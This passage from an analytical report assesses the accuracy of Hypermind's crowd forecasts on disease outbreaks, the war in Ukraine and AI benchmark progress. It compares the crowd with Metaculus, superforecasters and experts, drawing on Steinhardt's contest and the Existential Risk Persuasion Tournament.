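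*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports the project's finding that team polls can beat markets, which is relevant to choosing a Hypermind product. But the experiment tested ordinary forecasters, whom *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), a follow-up study, describes as "sub-elite", so the advantage of polls may be different for a vetted panel. Mellers and colleagues also report that extremizing the average helped most with large numbers of people working alone, and was unnecessary for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew. A client who hires a small panel of Hypermind's best forecasters and lets them confer should ask whether the software will still extremize their average.

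A client may be able to use both methods together. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone.

In interviews and columns, Servan-Schreiber often cites the Good Judgment Project's most famous result, that its best amateur forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%. The analysts traded in a market, while the amateurs answered polls that an algorithm combined, so the gap reflects the methods as well as the people. The result also doesn't measure the accuracy of Hypermind's own panel.

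The agencies later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined people with statistical models. Mellers and colleagues describe one team's system for questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. Forecasters could see and use a model's prediction, and the system weighted people and models partly by their past accuracy. The system was more accurate than people alone. Sell and colleagues list the competition among the programmes that gave Hypermind the experience to build Prescience, but they don't describe or score the company's part in it.

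### Forecasting disease with Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins project gives a much more direct measure of Prescience. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 volunteers made 10,750 forecasts on 61 questions about 19 diseases. Sell and colleagues report that the crowd's average Brier score was 0.238, 48% better than the 0.460 from giving every possible answer equal odds. The crowd did worse than equal odds on only six questions. On the 54 questions that allowed a fair comparison with individuals, the typical volunteer did no better than equal odds, and no volunteer did better than the crowd.

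Hypermind's lower Brier score on disease (0.238, against 0.322 on politics) doesn't show that it forecasts disease better. Three-quarters of the disease questions asked for a range, such as 21–100 or 101–300 cases, and the researchers scored these with a version of the Brier score that penalises near misses less. With three or four possible answers, equal odds would score about 0.7 on the ordinary version, rather than 0.460.

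According to Servan-Schreiber's column, the project's leader, Tara Kirk Sell, told Congress that the crowd typically predicted outcomes correctly about three weeks ahead. The published figures are roughly consistent with this. The average question lasted 47 days, and the correct answer became the crowd's permanent favourite 46% of the way through on average, which leaves about 25 days. In some cases, the crowd settled on the correct answer partly because other answers had already become impossible. On one 21-day question, the correct range, which contained the final count of 48 countries, became the permanent favourite on day 12, the same day that official reports ruled out one of the other three ranges.

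Forecasters didn't need expertise in disease to do well. The 132 who came from Hypermind's vetted group made up 23% of the participants but took five of the top ten places, and only 11 of the 132 reported a professional background in health. The winner was a public-health professional who also had a record on Hypermind. Servan-Schreiber's column mentions 500 public-health professionals, but the paper's figures imply about 300.

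When Covid-19 appeared, the crowd correctly forecast explosive growth, although some of its forecasts remained uncertain. Some answer ranges were set too low, so forecasters could not say how bad they expected an outbreak to get. The researchers also voided six other questions because the wording or the result was unclear, and they did not publish the data. Forecasters seemed to do better where official figures were reliable and frequent, so the method may be weakest in the countries that most need extra warning. The study compared the crowd with equal odds and with its own members, but not with epidemiologists' models. A health agency that already has a model would need to run both on the same questions to find out whether the crowd adds anything.

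### Glimt and the war in Ukraine

Neither the Swedish defence agency nor Hypermind appears to have published an accuracy score for Glimt, the agency's forecasting site. The website advertises "uncanny accuracy", according to Slashdot's *Sweden's Crowd-Forecasting Platform 'Glimt' Helps Ukraine Make Wartime Predictions*, which summarises a report by France 24. Servan-Schreiber calls Glimt the first use of public crowd forecasting in a state's wartime decisions. He told Agenda Pública that Ukrainian analysts ask about matters such as Russian inflation, missile strikes on Kyiv and which town will fall next, so the forecasts could be useful.

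Outsiders can check one forecast. In spring 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its own forecasters and those of Glimt and Metaculus when a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would begin. No such ceasefire took effect that year, so the correct answer was "not before 2026". On 8 May, RAND's crowd gave that answer a 72% chance, Glimt's 60% and Metaculus's 47%. Glimt had 1,608 people on the question and RAND had 77, but more than a quarter of RAND's forecasters had strong accuracy records. Answers to a second question, about how long a ceasefire would last if one began in 2025, can't be scored because no such ceasefire began.

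## How it did on AI progress

Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and exams. The main evidence comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned for his research group in 2021. Most other forecasters also expected slower progress, so it is hard to tell how much of the error was specific to Hypermind.

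### The Steinhardt contest

The contest had six questions, two about the geopolitics of AI and four about its future capabilities, according to *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), the announcement on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 per question, with the yearly amount rising from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. In August and September 2021, participants made predictions for 30 June of each of those four years. They entered a probability distribution, which shows how likely they thought each possible value was, rather than a single number.

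Each of the four capability questions asked for the best score any AI system would have achieved on a different benchmark, or standard test. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still recognise images altered to fool it.

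MATH looked especially hard. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the test's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger. They thought substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as bigger models. Hypermind's crowd predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had released the test, thought the 2025 figure remarkably high. He wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%.

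| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error | Inside the 90% credible interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low | Yes |

A 90% credible interval is the range in which a forecaster puts 90% of the probability, so about one result in ten should fall outside it. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. They weren't fully independent, because MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so one surprise could produce both misses. But the MATH result was far enough from the forecast to be a serious error on its own.

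Timing made the error look worse. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Until then the record had been about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the crowd's 12.7% would have been slightly too high, but its forecast of 21% for the following year would have been far too low. Minerva had reached roughly the level that the crowd expected in 2025.

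The two geopolitical questions were about the computing power behind large AI experiments. In 2021 the largest American experiment used about six times as much as the largest Chinese one, but the crowd expected China to be ahead by 2025. Steinhardt left both questions out of his reviews of the results, so Hypermind's published record doesn't include them.

### From 2023 to 2025

Hypermind accepted forecasts for June 2023 until 14 August 2022, so participants could take Minerva into account. This time the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell within the crowd's range. But OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, far outside the crowd's range for that benchmark.

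The crowd's error on MMLU is harder to excuse than its error on MATH the year before. In July 2022 its median forecast was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly that this seemed too low, because he calculated that a model combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla, two existing models, would already score 74.2%. The crowd still had a month to adjust. Forecasters could have expected more than 72.5% without foreseeing a breakthrough, although predicting 86.4% would have been much harder.

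Steinhardt then ranked five sets of forecasts. He put the Metaculus crowd first, narrowly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters (generalists with strong records) from a separate tournament. Hypermind came last, entirely because of its MMLU forecast. Steinhardt thought it had done better than Metaculus and himself on MATH, where its range was narrower and still included the result. The tournament's participants had forecast 2024 rather than 2023, so he compared them with the others indirectly, mainly through newer Metaculus forecasts. Hypermind clearly did worse than Metaculus on one of two questions, but that is too little evidence to rank the platforms in general.

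Neither Steinhardt nor Hypermind appears to have published a final scoring for 2024 and 2025. By June 2023, the MATH record of 69.6% was already above the crowd's original forecasts of 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Because a record can't fall, the 2024 forecast was less than half the true figure. The 2025 forecast was at least 42 points too low if the contest counted the same scores as Metaculus, whose question Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

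It matters whether two platforms count the same scores. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Forecasters disagreed about whether this score should count, because the competitions the problems came from don't allow calculators. Metaculus' question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and still had no ruling that October.

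Participants made these long-range forecasts in 2021 and could revise them in later rounds. These first forecasts show how far off the crowd was initially, but a client who followed the updates would have seen higher numbers.

### Small prizes and a restrictive form

The results may have been poor partly because the prizes were too small to get many people to work hard, for example by reading the latest research papers. Steinhardt estimated that 60 to 70 people answered each benchmark question, so the prizes came to about $80 per person for all four years, or $20 for each yearly forecast. The first year paid even less. If the six questions shared that year's $3,000 equally, each had $500, or about $8 per participant.

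The fixed prize pool also discouraged participants from helping one another. Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the forecasting site INFER, took part and complained that the question pages had very little discussion. He posted links to his own reasoning to encourage others to do the same. He also thought the questions mostly tested skill at extending existing trend curves, and suggested asking people who disagreed about AI to debate and write questions about their main disagreements.

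Lifland's strongest complaint was that the form for entering forecasts limited the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a curve spreads around its average. The limits varied by question, and he wanted wider curves than they allowed on every question. The example below shows how large the effect can be. It uses the crowd's MMLU forecast of 57.1% and the result of 67.5%, and assumes a symmetrical bell curve with one of two invented standard deviations.

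| Standard deviation | Distance from forecast to result | Chance of a result at least this high | Top of the 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.6 standard deviations | 0.5% | 63.7% |
| 8 points | 1.3 standard deviations | 10% | 70.3% |

The result looks almost impossible under the narrower curve but only mildly surprising under the wider one, where it falls inside the interval, although the central forecast is equally far off in both. The form could therefore mislead a client who uses the range to plan for bad cases, even if every forecaster had sensible doubts.

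The same explanation doesn't work for MATH, where the error of 37.6 points would still be 4.7 standard deviations with the wider curve. The standard deviation would have to be about 23 points for the interval to include the result, and a symmetrical curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, would give nearly a 30% chance to scores below zero. Forecasters needed a lopsided curve, with most of the probability near the current score and a long tail towards higher scores. Metaculus let people build such shapes by combining several curves, which Lifland couldn't do on Hypermind.

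Looking back, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a better form would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he hadn't used the full spread available to him, and he was 90% sure that the result would have landed above his 95th percentile even with a better form.

Some forecasts may also have been out of date. After the 2023 results, one participant asked whether Hypermind had included predictions that people had entered the previous year and never revised, but there is no published answer. The Johns Hopkins disease project kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts. Doing the same in the AI contest would have reduced this problem, but nobody has confirmed that Hypermind did. Old forecasts can't explain the 2022 misses, because everyone entered theirs within the same two months.

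Everyone also had to forecast at least nine months ahead in the first round and more than ten in the second. This makes the contest a harder test than Hypermind's public market, whose published scores include prices from the last days before an event.

Finally, the participants may not have known enough about AI. Steinhardt later said that the forecasters he got from Hypermind either weren't especially good at AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. He had chosen Hypermind over Good Judgment, another forecasting company, because of Open Philanthropy's funding, and he thought the two might have different kinds of forecasters. At least one participant stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result months before the public did. Confidentiality can keep the people who know most about unreleased AI systems out of any forecasting contest, even one with large prizes.

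### Other forecasters made the same mistake

Low pay, a poor form and inexperience don't fully explain the crowd's errors, because several forecasters without those handicaps did not do much better. Lifland had a strong record and an interest in AI, yet he predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He still finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 ranking, slightly better than average, which suggests that few participants expected the jump.

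Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their good record and interest in AI. They received a high hourly rate and used software that allowed a curve of any shape. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. Their forecast is the best evidence that the MATH result was a real surprise and that Hypermind's methods were not the main reason it seemed like one. But it covers only one question, and Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's may not be independent.

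In 2022 Steinhardt believed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd. He had no recorded predictions to prove it and relied on informal conversations, including one with a person who had called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. A year later, after seeing experts do fairly well in formal forecasts, he became more optimistic about them. Experts who agree to record forecasts may be better than average, and writing down a forecast for a prize may also make them think harder.

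The largest comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in 2022 about AI and other global risks. The organisers' 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
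|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' errors are especially relevant to Hypermind because it also sells the judgement of generalists with good records. The superforecasters had less excuse than the people who forecast MATH in 2021, since Minerva appeared during the tournament. One participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating AI. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but they also gave each one a probability below 50%. Hiring AI experts would probably have reduced Hypermind's error but not eliminated it.

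Across all 38 questions that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, and the median of their forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. The organisers say this is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events.

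Extending the trend in MATH scores wouldn't have fixed the 2021 forecast, because scores had hardly risen. A better guide was how quickly AI had improved on other new language tests. On one, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly what later happened on MATH. Lifland concluded that he had paid too little attention to such cases, and to how many easy improvements remained once GPT-3 had drawn researchers to language models. The comparison is easier to make in hindsight, but the LAMBADA result was available at the time and would have justified giving much more probability to high scores.

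### The Open Philanthropy tournament

Open Philanthropy's $121,124 contract with Hypermind should have produced much better evidence than two years of results on a few benchmarks. The tournament covered Open Philanthropy's four themes of hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact, and forecasters on Hypermind and Metaculus were given the same questions. This was probably the contest on AI up to 2023 that offered about $7,000 in prizes, in which case about 94% of the contract paid for something other than prizes.

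The published analysis covers only the Metaculus half. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear results by June 2023. The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be chance.

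This pattern is a reason not to correct every AI forecast upwards because of what happened on MATH. A client who asks when a model will pass an exam has good reason to worry that the crowd is too cautious, but the same correction could worsen a forecast of research output or hardware. Prieto also warns that some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, since many of the supercomputers they covered run scientific simulations rather than AI models.

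Metaculus did poorly overall, even though it came first in Steinhardt's comparison. Its average score in the tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 on all its questions with numerical answers. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely gets zero. About 30% of Metaculus's forecasts scored below zero. A prospective client could ask Hypermind for its forecasts on the same questions to see whether they were better or worse.

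### The OECD's forecasts for 2030

The OECD's project was about the effects of AI on society, which are harder to measure than test scores. Its group of AI experts had identified 21 possible benefits of AI and 38 risks. In June 2024, according to the OECD's minutes, the foresight unit planned to have both the experts and a crowd of superforecasters estimate the probabilities of such developments, and to compare their answers. The unit had never used the method and called the exercise an experiment to test whether it was useful for policy.

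The OECD's public accounts of the work that followed don't include any of the questions or probabilities. Hypermind lists the OECD's 2024 report *Futures of Global AI Governance* among research with or about the company. But when governments met to discuss that subject in October, the organisers built the meeting around scenarios (OECD, 2024). A summary of the expert group's next meeting also mentions the scenarios but not the forecasts (OECD, 2025). The project therefore shows that a major public body was willing to try Hypermind's method, but not that the forecasts were accurate or influenced policy.

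Since the forecasts run to 2030, most of them probably couldn't be scored yet even if they were public. A good record on shorter questions may not help much in judging them. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Optimists and pessimists about the long-term risks had done about equally well on the short-term questions, so those scores gave little indication of whom to believe.
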